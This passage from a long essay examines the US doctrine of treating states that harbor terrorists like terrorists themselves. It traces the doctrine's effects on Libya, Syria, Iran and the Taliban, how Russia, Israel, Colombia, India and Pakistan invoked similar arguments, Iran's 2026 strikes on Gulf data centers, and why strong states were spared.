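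Defenders of the harboring doctrine point to Libya's 2003 settlement. That August, Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials in the Lockerbie case and agreed to pay the victims' families up to $2.7 billion. The UN lifted its sanctions in September, and in December Qaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Libya had approached Britain about a weapons deal in March, the month the United States invaded Iraq. Qaddafi may well have moved faster because he feared that Libya would be invaded next.

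Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial in 1999, more than two years before the doctrine existed, in return for the suspension of UN sanctions. By Collins's account, it had also stopped supporting terrorism by then. At most, the threat of 2001 helped keep Libya on that course and extended the bargain to its weapons. The settlement also depended on Qaddafi seeing that sanctions would end as he met each demand. In 2011 NATO intervened over his treatment of an uprising, not over terrorism, and its air power helped Libyan rebels overthrow him. Other governments considering a similar bargain may doubt that it would protect them for long.

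### When hosts turn on their guests

In *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012), the political scientist David Carter studied terrorist groups rather than their sponsors. He used data on how long the groups survived, and distinguished those their enemies destroyed by force from those that fell apart from within. Money and other resources from a sponsor helped groups hold together, but groups with a safe haven in a sponsor's territory were more likely to be destroyed by the state they were fighting.

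Carter attributes the higher risk to hosts informing on the groups they shelter. A government that fears a military operation on its soil can reduce the danger by telling the attacker where to find the group's members. If he is right, threats against hosts can work without any public change of policy, and a group may be safer with no host than with one that fears attack. The statistics show the higher risk but don't show that informing caused it. Groups with a fixed base may simply be easier to find. Carter also measured what happened to the groups, so his results don't show whether threats make governments less likely to sponsor them.

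Syria behaved much as Carter would expect, at least for a while. In 2002 it interrogated Mohamad Zammar, who had recruited some of the 11 September hijackers, and warned the United States of a plot against its forces in Bahrain. Levitt expected the State Department to give it some credit for this. But the Syrian government also tolerated a network that moved recruits from Europe to a jihadist stronghold in northern Iraq. Levitt cited Italian court documents and wiretaps that described Syria as a hub for these recruits that year.

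The traffic of jihadists through Syria became much more dangerous to Americans after the invasion of Iraq. In 2007 US forces captured about 700 personnel records of foreign recruits near Sinjar, in northern Iraq. Almost all the recruits had entered from Syria. Some officials in Washington had talked of Syria as a possible next target, so its rulers had a reason to keep the American army busy in Iraq. If that was their motive, the threat increased Syrian support for terrorists. The motive is hard to prove, because Syria denied helping the fighters and could blame its long desert border. But Syria clearly did not close its territory to jihadists after the US overthrew the government next door.

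### Iran's al-Qaeda prisoners

Several al-Qaeda leaders fled to Iran when the Taliban fell. Levitt wrote in April 2003 that Iran was sheltering two men who headed the group's military committee, along with dozens of others. He cited an Arab intelligence officer's claim that Iran had ordered some operatives to leave but had said they might one day be "called on" to help. The officer was anonymous, and the officer's government may have had its own quarrel with Iran. If the claim is true, Iran reduced its visible support while keeping the option to resume it.

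Iran deported many of the lower-ranking al-Qaeda fugitives to their home countries. From 2003 it held the most important ones in conditions ranging from prison to house arrest, apparently as bargaining chips and as a guarantee that al-Qaeda would not attack Iran. In 2015 it reportedly released several in exchange for an Iranian diplomat whom al-Qaeda was holding in Yemen. One of these men, Abu Muhammad al-Masri, was living in Tehran in August 2020 when gunmen, reportedly Israeli agents, shot him dead. In 2023 the State Department said that another, Sayf al-Adl, was based in Iran. UN monitors now describe him as al-Qaeda's de facto leader.

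The doctrine has no category for a state like Iran, which imprisoned al-Qaeda members but would not hand them over. Their imprisonment was a partial success, because they could do little for al-Qaeda during the years of strict custody. It is doubtful that the American threat produced this result, because Iran's Shiite government had its own reasons to fear a Sunni movement that regarded Shiites as heretics.

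### The Taliban's promise

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar, on the withdrawal of American troops. The Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or anyone else use Afghanistan to threaten the United States and its allies. They also promised not to host groups that posed such a threat, and to stop them from recruiting, training and raising money. They did not promise to expel al-Qaeda's members or renounce the group, so they agreed to less than Bush had demanded in September 2001.

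On 31 July 2022 an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's successor, on the balcony of a house in central Kabul. American officials said that senior members of the Haqqani network, whose leader was the Taliban's interior minister, had known he was there. The Taliban said they had not known, which is a weak defense because he was living in a wealthy district of a capital they policed. Secretary of State Antony Blinken accused the Taliban of grossly violating the Doha agreement, but the United States did not attack them, even though Bush had said in 2001 that it would make no distinction between terrorists and those who harbor them.

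The Taliban had as much reason as any government to take the doctrine seriously, because the United States had carried out its threat against them in full and fought them for twenty years. But they won the war, so they may have learned that they could survive being punished for harboring terrorists, rather than that they should stop harboring them. After the American withdrawal, they could also reasonably assume that no president would invade again soon. They had personal reasons to keep hosting al-Qaeda as well, since it has sworn allegiance to the Taliban's leader and members of the two movements have married into each other's families.

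### What UN monitors report

A team of experts monitors the Taliban for the Security Council. Its sixteenth report, attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 December 2025 from the Chair* (2025), calls the Taliban's claim that no terrorist groups operate in or from Afghanistan "not credible." The monitors found that the Taliban still hosted and supported al-Qaeda, that senior al-Qaeda commanders reportedly lived in Kabul, and that some al-Qaeda members worked in the security forces and government bodies.

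UN monitors published their seventeenth report on 3 December 2026. According to Afghan Paper's *شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian-language account of the report, relations between the Taliban and al-Qaeda remain close, and no UN member state has backed the Taliban's denials. One government estimates that al-Qaeda has at most 100 members in Afghanistan, 15 of them Arabs, and that the Taliban have forced them to stay in their homes. The report also places the two leaders of al-Qaeda's South Asian branch in Kabul. According to Ariana News' *Islamic Emirate rejects latest UN report on Afghanistan* (2026), the Taliban's spokesman rejected the report within days.

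Even allowing for error, 100 people confined to their homes are very different from the large training camps of the years before 2001. The figure of 100 may leave out most of the South Asian branch, which the monitors put at 200 to 300 members in 2025. The monitors also wrote in 2025 that the Taliban keep tight control of al-Qaeda and curb its activities abroad because they know the risks of its presence. This is the best evidence that the threat had a lasting effect. Omar told bin Laden not to attack the United States but could not or would not enforce the order. His successors seem to enforce it, so they may still harbor al-Qaeda but no longer let it attack Americans.

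The quiet has other explanations. Years of American raids and drone strikes killed many of the people who could have organized a large attack. *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, Chu Hai College's summary of the monitors' mid-2026 report on al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, describes al-Qaeda's senior leaders as marginalized and its ability to attack abroad as unclear. If al-Qaeda cannot attack, the Taliban do not need to restrain it. The Taliban also want foreign recognition, which only Russia had given them by late 2025, and a plot traced to Kabul would end their hopes of getting more.

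The Taliban show much less restraint toward Pakistan. They give money and room to operate to the Pakistani Taliban, or TTP, a separate movement fighting Pakistan's government. One member state reported that the TTP leader's family received about $43,000 a month. After Pakistan responded with air strikes and closed the border, at an estimated cost to Afghanistan of $1 million a day, the Taliban moved 2,000 TTP fighters and relatives away from the border and privately warned the group to limit its attacks, but did not end their support. By December 2026 the TTP had 6,000 to 7,000 fighters in Afghanistan, and its attacks were at their highest level since the spring of 2022. Actual, repeated punishment has therefore brought only partial concessions from the Taliban, though the monitors doubted in 2025 that the Taliban could suppress the TTP even if they wanted to.

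The monitors depend heavily on what governments tell them, and several of those governments are hostile to the Taliban. In 2026, one government gave them the locations of suspected training camps. Satellite images showed construction that did not look civilian, but the monitors said they could not confirm from this what the sites were. Al-Qaeda's presence in Kabul is much better established than its numbers or its freedom to act, because Zawahiri's death there has already disproved the Taliban's denials once.

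### Why the effect is hard to isolate

No study appears to have separated the effect of the 2001 declaration from that of other events at the time. In the same months, the United States invaded Afghanistan, the Security Council ordered all states to deny terrorists safe haven, and police and banks began to cooperate far more closely. A government that stopped supporting a terrorist group in 2002 could have been responding to any of these. There are also only about a dozen serious state sponsors to compare, and they differ in almost every relevant respect. With so few cases, reclassifying Libya alone can change the result.

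Counts of state sponsorship miss hidden support, which makes the doctrine look more effective than it was. After 2001, governments risked more by sponsoring terrorism openly, so they had more reason to use front groups and deniable payments. The monitors describe one such front, Ittihad-ul-Mujahideen Pakistan, which appeared in April 2025 and lets the TTP and al-Qaeda's South Asian branch attack Pakistan while denying involvement. A researcher who relied on public admissions would record a decline in sponsorship even if governments had only changed their methods.

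The count may also understate the threat's effect, because it misses restraint that nobody observed. Some governments may have turned away al-Qaeda fugitives in the winter of 2001 because they saw what was happening to the Taliban, and such refusals leave no public record. Pakistan's abrupt change of policy in September 2001 is the clearest visible response to an American threat, partly because Musharraf decided in about a day, too quickly for slower causes to explain it. For most other governments, the evidence would have to come from internal records, like the Syrian vice president's papers on the expulsion of Öcalan, and very few such records covering the years after 2001 have become public.

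## How other states used the same argument

Within a year of the 11 September attacks, Russia used the American argument against Georgia, a friend of the United States. Israel, Colombia, India and Pakistan later used similar arguments to justify strikes on foreign soil. Iran gave different reasons for attacking American companies' data centers in the Gulf states in 2026, although the attacks look at first like the harboring doctrine applied to companies.

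### Russia and Georgia, 2002

The Pankisi Gorge is an 11-mile valley in Georgia near the border with Chechnya. After Russian troops entered Chechnya in 1999 to fight separatist rebels, up to 6,000 Chechens fled to the gorge, according to *Georgia's Pankisi Gorge*, a report for the US Congress (Nichol, 2003). Georgia had little control there and tended to tolerate former fighters who stayed quiet.

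On 11 September 2002, President Vladimir Putin accused Georgia of sheltering Chechen fighters and people who had helped prepare the attacks on the United States. His statement, sent to the Security Council in Lavrov's *Letter dated 11 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative* (2002), described places where governments are "unable or unwilling" to counter terrorists. Putin said Georgia was ignoring Resolution 1373, the Council's order to deny terrorists safe haven. He reserved Russia's right of self-defense and asked his generals for proposals on air strikes. But he said none of this would be necessary if Georgia controlled its territory and prevented attacks, a clearer assurance than the Taliban got in October 2001.

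Russian aircraft had apparently already bombed Georgia. RFE/RL (2002) reported that one raid killed a villager, though Russia denied the raids. In Adamia's *Identical letters dated 15 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Georgia* (2002), President Eduard Shevardnadze answered that Georgia had not attacked Russia and that most of the fighters were Russian citizens whom Russian forces had driven across the border. He invited international experts to visit any site at any time.

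The United States deplored the bombing and declared its "unequivocal opposition" to unilateral Russian action in Georgia. Nichol observed that the harboring doctrine put the country in an awkward position. Secretary of State Powell said that he would not lecture the Russians on self-defense and that Georgia had an obligation to stop terrorism too.

Georgia sent troops into the gorge in late August, but many of the fighters escaped, some to Chechnya and others to different parts of the Georgian border. In October Georgia extradited five suspects, and the two presidents agreed to cooperate on the border. Putin then said he would not carry out his threat if Georgia kept the agreement, according to Interfax's *No obstacles for implementing accords with Shevardnadze*.

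Pearlman and Atzili would not expect a host as weak as Georgia to comply. But Georgia had unusual help from the United States, which was spending $64 million to train up to 2,000 Georgian troops, partly so that Georgia could control the gorge without Russia. Russia's complaint turned out to have some basis, as there was evidence by early 2003 that Chechen rebels and 80 to 100 foreign fighters had set up at least two training camps in the gorge.

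### Israel in Syria and Lebanon

On 4 October 2003 a suicide bomber killed 19 people at a restaurant in Haifa, Israel. Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian group with headquarters in Damascus, claimed responsibility. The next day Israeli aircraft struck Ein Saheb, near Damascus, which Israel described as a training camp for several Palestinian groups. At the UN Security Council's *4836th meeting* (2003), Israel's ambassador, Dan Gillerman, accused Syria of giving such groups safe harbor, money and training, and of helping to direct their attacks. Syria called the target a civilian site. Another Palestinian group said the site was its former base, and the strike injured one guard, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Sunday, October 5, 2003*.

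Gillerman told reporters that Syria's complaint was like bin Laden asking for a Council meeting after 9/11, DefenceTalk reported. Negroponte, who had written the American letter of October 2001, chaired the meeting on Syria's complaint. It ended without a vote on Syria's draft resolution, and the United States did not condemn the strike, according to Al Bawaba's *Israeli strike on Syria* (2003). The United States instead told Syria to stop harboring terrorists. Islamic Jihad's leaders stayed in Damascus for years.

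Israel went much further against Lebanon. On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah fighters crossed the border, captured two Israeli soldiers and killed others. The Lebanese government disavowed the raid, but Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, said Lebanon was responsible and would bear the consequences. The Israeli army wanted to make the Lebanese state its main target. Atzili writes that American pressure to protect Lebanon's prime minister kept this from becoming official policy, but that the army did much of it anyway. Israel bombed Beirut's airport, roads and bridges as well as Hezbollah. The war killed more than 1,100 people in Lebanon and about 160 Israelis.

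Reinold (2011) found in *State Weakness, Irregular Warfare, and the Right to Self-Defense Post-9/11* that most governments thought Israel's force disproportionate. A UN commission of inquiry found a pattern of "excessive, indiscriminate and disproportionate" force against civilians. The philosopher Michael Walzer disagreed, arguing that Lebanon had failed in its duty to stop the attacks and that proportionality should take account of the future raids Israel was trying to prevent.

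The bombing did not enable Lebanon to disarm Hezbollah, but Israeli officials kept making the same threat. By 2018 one minister was promising that in the next war Israel would "not differentiate" between Lebanon and Hezbollah. When war came in March 2026, Israel destroyed at least eight bridges over the Litani River, saying that Hezbollah moved weapons across them. New Lines Magazine's *Does Israel Prefer Weak Neighbors?* (2026) reports that Lebanon's president had offered to negotiate Hezbollah's disarmament, but that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, ordered talks only in April, after weeks of bombing. By then the fighting had displaced more than a million of Lebanon's 5.8 million people, leaving the government even less able to act.

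### Colombia's raid into Ecuador

On 1 March 2008 Colombia bombed a FARC camp just inside Ecuador, killing Raúl Reyes, one of the group's top commanders, and about two dozen others. Colombian forces then crossed the border to collect his body and his computers. Colombia called the raid self-defense and said files on the computers showed that Ecuadorian officials had dealings with the FARC. Ecuador replied that its contacts were about freeing hostages.

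Within days the Organization of American States declared the raid a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty. President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia then apologized and promised not to repeat it. On 17 March the organization's foreign ministers formally rejected the raid, though the United States would not join that part of the resolution. Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations and did not fully restore them until late 2010. The raid succeeded against the FARC, but Colombia lost Ecuador's cooperation, which it needed to police their long border.

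### India and Pakistan

India has used both pressure and force against host states. In the early 2000s it pressed Bhutan to remove Indian separatists who had moved there. According to the online magazine South Asian Voices, Bhutan attacked their camps in December 2003 with logistical and medical help from India, in its first military operation in 140 years. India had helped strengthen Bhutan's army and had avoided acting alone, which might have weakened Bhutan's king politically.

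Pakistan was a much harder target. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing by the Pakistan-based group Jaish-e-Mohammad, India bombed what it said was one of the group's camps at Balakot. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and proposed an independent investigation. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist bases. India said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities, but it bombed air bases after Pakistan retaliated. The two countries stopped fighting on 10 May.

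Two days later Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would "not differentiate between the government sponsoring terrorism and the masterminds of terrorism," according to the transcript on PMIndia, his office's website. The wording is close to Bush's sentence of 11 September, although "sponsoring" is narrower than "harboring." Modi claimed that the 9/11 attacks had roots in places like the ones India had just struck, but he did not cite the American precedent. He said the presence of senior army officers at the militants' funerals was evidence that Pakistan sponsored terrorism. He also said that nuclear threats would not protect terrorist bases.

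Modi said India's strikes killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they killed dozens of civilians. Most governments called for restraint without condemning India, though Israel openly supported India and Turkey sided with Pakistan. Pakistan's government did not admit to sponsoring terrorists, and later that month it promoted its army chief to field marshal. If India hoped to turn Pakistanis against their army, the strikes probably had the opposite effect.

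### The strike on Doha

On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a residential compound in Doha where Hamas leaders had gathered to discuss an American proposal for a ceasefire in Gaza. The leaders survived. Hamas said the strike killed five people connected with the group, including its chief negotiator's son, and Qatar said it also killed a Qatari security officer. Israel linked the strike to a shooting in Jerusalem the day before, in which Hamas gunmen killed six people, and to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

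Israel has invoked the American precedent more openly than any other government. Netanyahu said that Israel "did exactly what America did" in Afghanistan and in the raid that killed bin Laden, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel 'Did Exactly What America Did'* (2025). He accused Qatar of harboring and financing terrorists and warned that Israel would act if Qatar did not expel them or bring them to justice. At the Security Council, Israel's ambassador cited Resolution 1373 and asked why other states objected to Israel's actions when France had struck terrorists in Africa and Britain had struck them in Iraq and Syria.

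Qatar's prime minister, Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, answered that Israel had attacked a mediator. The United Nations' *Israeli Strikes in Qatar Risk 'New and Perilous Chapter'* records him saying that the Taliban also had an office in Doha and that the United States had never targeted their negotiators there. The charge of financing Hamas was also awkward for Netanyahu because, according to New Lines Magazine, he had encouraged Qatar before October 2023 to send about $30 million a month to Hamas-ruled Gaza.

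All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strikes in a statement that did not name Israel, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council, With US Support, Condemns Strikes on Qatar* (2025). By early October, Netanyahu had apologized to Qatar, and President Trump had promised in an executive order to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. Qatar therefore had more protection than before the strikes, and it still hosted Hamas.

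### Pakistan and Afghanistan

Pakistan has itself become an accuser, blaming the Taliban for attacks by the TTP, the Pakistani movement they shelter. In October 2025 explosions in Kabul, which the Taliban blamed on Pakistan, led to the worst border fighting in years. Pakistan hit Taliban positions as well as what it called militant camps before Qatar and Turkey mediated a truce. In late February 2026 Pakistan bombed Kabul and Kandahar, and its defense minister spoke of "open war" with the Taliban government.

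Outside governments mostly urged the two sides to negotiate, though the United States said it supported Pakistan's right to defend itself. The Taliban have few allies abroad, and Pakistan could cite years of UN reports on their support for the TTP. The Taliban continued to support the TTP after the strikes.

### Iran and the data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against them and against Gulf states that host American bases. Its drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby, Amazon told Fortune (2026). The attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that they are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a war.

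Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain center for supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, including the AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks. But heise's *Iran* warned that nobody could verify the Iranian statement and that it might have been made up afterward to excuse accidental hits.

That doubt is weaker for the later attacks. On 31 March Iran threatened Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026). Two days later its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain in response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July they claimed another strike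 on Amazon in Bahrain. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) described it as retaliation for American strikes on the site of a nuclear power plant. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reported that satellite images supported the claim of a hit, but gave Iran's reason as the US military's use of AI on Amazon's platform.

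The Gulf states thus suffered partly because they hosted American companies. But Iran complained that the companies were helping an army at war with it, or that the United States had attacked. In these statements, Iran did not accuse Bahrain or the Emirates of failing to control a dangerous company, and it objected to how the US military used AI, not to the risks of developing it.

Lieberman, in *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, sees Iran's wider campaign as a way to influence Washington. Iran could not defeat the United States, so it threatened Gulf states whose welfare mattered to the Americans. In triadic coercion, the attacker wants the host itself to act, as when Israel bombed Lebanon to make it act against Hezbollah. On Lieberman's reading, Iran instead hurt the Gulf states so that the United States would hold back. This strategy would work just as well against a host that had done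 nothing wrong. In March 2026 the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbors, with Russia and China abstaining.

### Where the force fell

Leaving Iran aside, the seven main cases compare as follows.

| Case | First targets | Later targets | Main response abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia in Georgia, 2002 | Border area used by fighters | None | United States opposed it |
| Israel in Syria, 2003 | Alleged training camp | None | Security Council took no vote |
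| Israel in Lebanon, 2006 | Hezbollah and Lebanese infrastructure | The same | Broad criticism of the scale |
| Colombia in Ecuador, 2008 | FARC camp | None | Organization of American States rejected it |
| India in Pakistan, 2025 | Alleged militant bases | Air bases | Calls for restraint |
| Israel in Qatar, 2025 | Hamas leaders | None | Security Council condemned it |
| Pakistan in Afghanistan, 2025–2026 | Alleged TTP targets | Taliban forces | Mediation |

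In six of the seven cases, the attacking state aimed first at the group, or said it did. The exception was Lebanon, where the attacking state hit the host's infrastructure from the start. India and Pakistan went on to attack the host's forces after the host fought back, so a strike on a group can turn into a war between states even if neither government planned one. Unlike the United States in Afghanistan, none of the attacking states overthrew the host's government.

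Whether other states accepted the argument depended more on who the host was than on how strong the evidence was, and acceptance neither grew nor shrank steadily over time. Israel had better evidence that Hamas leaders were in Doha, where they lived openly, than that the Ein Saheb camp in Syria was still in use, yet the Security Council condemned only the Doha strike. Syria had little support in Washington in 2003, whereas Qatar was a mediator and hosted a large American air base. Ecuador had the support of most of Latin America. Governments were most tolerant of brief strikes on groups whose hosts had few allies, and even then they usually stayed silent rather than endorse the argument.

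### A norm or a pretext

Reinold concludes that state practice after 2001 supported a wider right of self-defense, based on the idea that a sovereign state has a duty to control its territory. What governments said in these cases fits that view. Russia and Israel both cited Resolution 1373, and accused governments have tended to dispute the facts more than the duty. Georgia said it was clearing the gorge, Pakistan denied any part in the Pahalgam attack, and the Taliban deny that terrorist groups operate from Afghanistan. This is good evidence that governments accept a duty not to shelter terrorists, but weaker evidence that they accept a right to bomb states that do.

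Critics of Russia in 2002 considered its argument a mere pretext. Senator John McCain said that Putin had "appropriated American rhetoric" to justify subverting Georgia. A Wall Street Journal editorial, printed with his speech in the Congressional Record (2002), warned that countries could abuse the American doctrine to settle old scores or seize territory. (Both were discussing pre-emption, though Putin's argument was mainly about harboring.) The timing supports McCain, since Putin had been demanding that Georgia let Russian troops in since late 1999, almost two years before Bush announced the harboring doctrine. Israel had also been striking host states for decades before the announcement.

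India's record also suggests that the American precedent did not prompt states to act. India did not strike Pakistan after the December 2001 attack on its parliament, although the United States was then using the harboring argument to justify its war in Afghanistan. It held back again after Pakistan-based militants killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. It bombed Balakot in 2019, more than 17 years after the United States set the precedent.

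The precedent probably made such strikes easier to defend once a government had decided on them. Powell could hardly tell Russia that a state must tolerate terrorists across its border. In that sense the two views are compatible, because a pretext is more useful when other governments already accept part of it.

A government's reaction when a rival relies on the norm is one sign of whether it believes in the norm itself. In January 2025 India condemned Pakistani air strikes in Afghanistan and accused Pakistan of blaming its neighbors for its own failures. Four months later India bombed Pakistan, which denounced the strikes as aggression. Pakistan bombed Afghanistan again that autumn.

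## Why strong states were spared, and where AI companies are based

The United States also applied the harboring doctrine unevenly. It overthrew the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda but paid Pakistan billions of dollars while Pakistan sheltered the Taliban, and it never threatened Saudi Arabia or Germany, where al-Qaeda had found money and recruits. Critics say Washington enforced the doctrine only on weak states. That is nearly true of its use of force, though it did not attack every weak state that harbored terrorists.

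### The five countries Rumsfeld named

On the night of 11 September Rumsfeld mentioned Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan and Iran as possible harborers. The United States has since used force in all of them except Sudan, but shelter for al-Qaeda was the main reason only in Afghanistan.

Sudan is the best evidence against the critics. It had hosted bin Laden for five years, was poor and fighting a civil war, and could not have resisted for long. Yet a State Department action plan of 13 September 2001, published by the National Security Archive, listed Sudan among the governments that American diplomats would approach for support. Sudan shared intelligence, and the United States kept its sanctions but did not attack.

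The United States considered working with Iran too. According to Powell's talking points of the same day, Washington would "probe" whether Iran could help against the Taliban and bin Laden. Four months later Bush placed Iran in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and North Korea, but for more than two decades American pressure consisted mostly of sanctions. Ward (2026) reported that when President Trump went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, after repeated warnings about its nuclear and missile programs, he said the aim was to destroy its missiles and navy. Terrorism was a supporting argument. In the speech, published in FOX 13 Seattle's *Read Trump's full statement on Iran strikes*, Trump accused Iran of arming and funding terrorists across the region and said it was "probably involved" in the bombing of the USS Cole, which al-Qaeda carried out. These charges concerned active sponsorship of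 terrorism and had little to do with sheltering terrorists.

| Host | Link to terrorists | Conduct after 11 September | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Sheltered al-Qaeda | Refused to give up bin Laden | Overthrew the government in 2001 |
| Iraq | Sheltered Palestinian militants | Denied any tie to al-Qaeda | Overthrew the government in 2003 |
| Libya | Former active sponsor | Settled the Lockerbie case, gave up weapons programs | Lifted sanctions; joined a NATO air campaign in 2011 over an uprising |
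| Sudan | Hosted bin Laden until 1996 | Shared intelligence | Kept sanctions for years |
| Iran | Sponsors Hezbollah | Deported some al-Qaeda members, held others | Sanctions, then war, mainly over weapons |
| Saudi Arabia | Citizens financed al-Qaeda | Acted slowly until 2003 | Mostly private pressure |
| Pakistan | Patron of the Taliban | Helped against al-Qaeda, sheltered the Taliban | A threat, then aid |
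| Germany | Three of the four hijackers who flew the planes had lived in Hamburg | Made arrests, tightened its laws, sent troops to Afghanistan | Police cooperation |

Germany acted against terrorism without needing to be threatened. In 2002 it made membership in a foreign terrorist organization a crime, and a German court later sentenced a friend of the Hamburg pilots to 15 years in prison. Saudi Arabia's record is harder to excuse, because 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi citizens and the kingdom did little about al-Qaeda's donors until the group attacked Riyadh. The closest the United States came to penalizing the kingdom was in 2016, when Congress overrode President Obama's veto of a bill that let victims' families sue the Saudi government.

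### Iraq

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is hard to explain as enforcement of the doctrine, because in September 2001 the United States had looked for a link between Iraq and the attacks and found no convincing one. According to notes cited by the 9/11 Commission, Rumsfeld's instinct on the afternoon of the attacks was to hit Saddam Hussein as well as bin Laden. A Pentagon paper for the Camp David meeting named al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Iraq as the first targets. Wolfowitz argued on 17 September that even a 10 percent chance of Saddam's involvement would justify giving top priority to eliminating the threat, and he thought the real odds were much higher. The next day a memo from Clarke's office found no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks, and noted that bin Laden resented Saddam's secular regime. Bush set Iraq aside, and on 20 September he told the British prime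 minister, Tony Blair, that it was not the immediate problem.

The case for war in 2002 and 2003 rested mainly on Iraq's alleged chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Officials cited terrorism largely to make the weapons more frightening, arguing that Saddam might give them to a terrorist group. But the United States also accused Iraq of harboring terrorists. Congress's October 2002 resolution authorizing the war said that members of al-Qaeda were in Iraq and that Iraq "continues to aid and harbor" other terrorist organizations. In February 2003 Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was harboring a network led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant he linked to bin Laden. Bush repeated the accusation in his ultimatum to Saddam on 17 March. The formal justification the United States gave the Council three days later relied on older resolutions about Iraq's weapons.

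The accusation was partly true. Abu Nidal, whose Palestinian group had killed hundreds of people, lived in Baghdad until his death in August 2002, and Saddam paid the families of Palestinian suicide bombers. But the claim about al-Qaeda was wrong. In 2006 the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that Saddam had distrusted al-Qaeda, refused its requests for help, and tried and failed to capture Zarqawi. A study of captured Iraqi documents for the Pentagon, released in 2008, found no direct operational link between Iraq and al-Qaeda, but it did find that Iraq had given other groups a good deal of support. American inspectors never found the alleged stockpiles of banned weapons.

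Iraq therefore harbored terrorists in the plain sense, but so did Syria and Iran, and Pakistan's sheltering of the Taliban harmed American soldiers far more. Harboring cannot explain why Washington chose Iraq. Powell told the 9/11 Commission that Wolfowitz saw "using this event as a way to deal with the Iraq problem," and the doctrine was broad enough to be used for that.

### Explanations for the pattern

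How difficult and damaging officials expected a war to be at the time explains a lot about which states were spared. Iraq had lost much of its army in 1991 and had been under sanctions since, and the Bush administration thought the war would be short. Iran was much larger and could retaliate through Hezbollah and by attacking shipping in the Gulf. The war of 2026 suggests that earlier presidents were right to be wary. Trump predicted that it would last "four to five weeks," but half a year later no end was in sight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months Into the Iran War* (2026). Brookings judged that the United States had made little progress on most of its goals and had given Iran unprecedented control over the Strait of Hormuz. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December the two countries were still exchanging strikes and their talks had stalled.

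Nuclear weapons only partly explain why strong states were spared. Pakistan had them in September 2001, and the United States threatened it anyway, although the weapons made Washington more careful later. Saudi Arabia and Germany had none and were spared. North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but attacking it was already very dangerous because its artillery could have devastated Seoul.

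Alliances matter most in explaining why Saudi Arabia, which sold oil to the world and hosted American forces, was spared. In Germany's case, alliance is hard to separate from cooperation, because the United States can ask an ally with honest courts and competent police to make arrests. Cooperation also explains why Sudan was spared and why Pakistan got money for catching al-Qaeda members. But it does not explain why the United States was patient with Pakistan for sheltering the Taliban. Iraq was still trying to catch the man it would have had to hand over, so it could hardly have cooperated in that way.

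On this evidence, Washington mostly left cooperative hosts alone, whether they were weak or strong. The critics are right about the hosts that did not cooperate. Washington used force against them where it expected the war to be easy and had no alliance to lose.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that no country can act against every host at once, so it must choose its targets. A law against burglary can still be just even if the police catch only some burglars. This reply is good when the enforcer could publicly defend its choices, for example by citing how dangerous the group is or whether the host has refused to help. It easily accounts for the treatment of Germany and Sudan, but only partly for that of Pakistan. The United States had a reason to tolerate a harborer whose roads it needed, but that reason doesn't justify calling the policy "no distinction."

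The charge is most damaging where the United States itself was the host. Luis Posada Carriles, a Cuban exile and former CIA agent, was accused of planning the 1976 bombing of a Cuban airliner, which killed 73 people. He denied the accusation. Venezuela asked for his extradition in 2005, but an American immigration judge ruled that he might face torture there, and he lived in Florida until he died in 2018. The fear of torture may have been genuine, but the Taliban also had reasons for not handing over their guest, Osama bin Laden, and the United States did not accept them.

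Hypocrisy of this kind gives other governments grounds to doubt American motives, though it does not prove that sheltering terrorists is acceptable. A more practical problem is that hosts learn from selective enforcement what protects them. In 2011, as NATO bombed Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. A government that reasons this way will try to become dangerous or useful to Washington, and may continue to shelter terrorists.

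### Where the companies and computers are

Most frontier AI companies are based in the United States and China, the two countries that are hardest to coerce. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are nearby to the south. Among the leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou and Moonshot is in Beijing. Using figures up to August 2026, Poleg added up the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in a large public database and found that the two countries account for nearly all of it.

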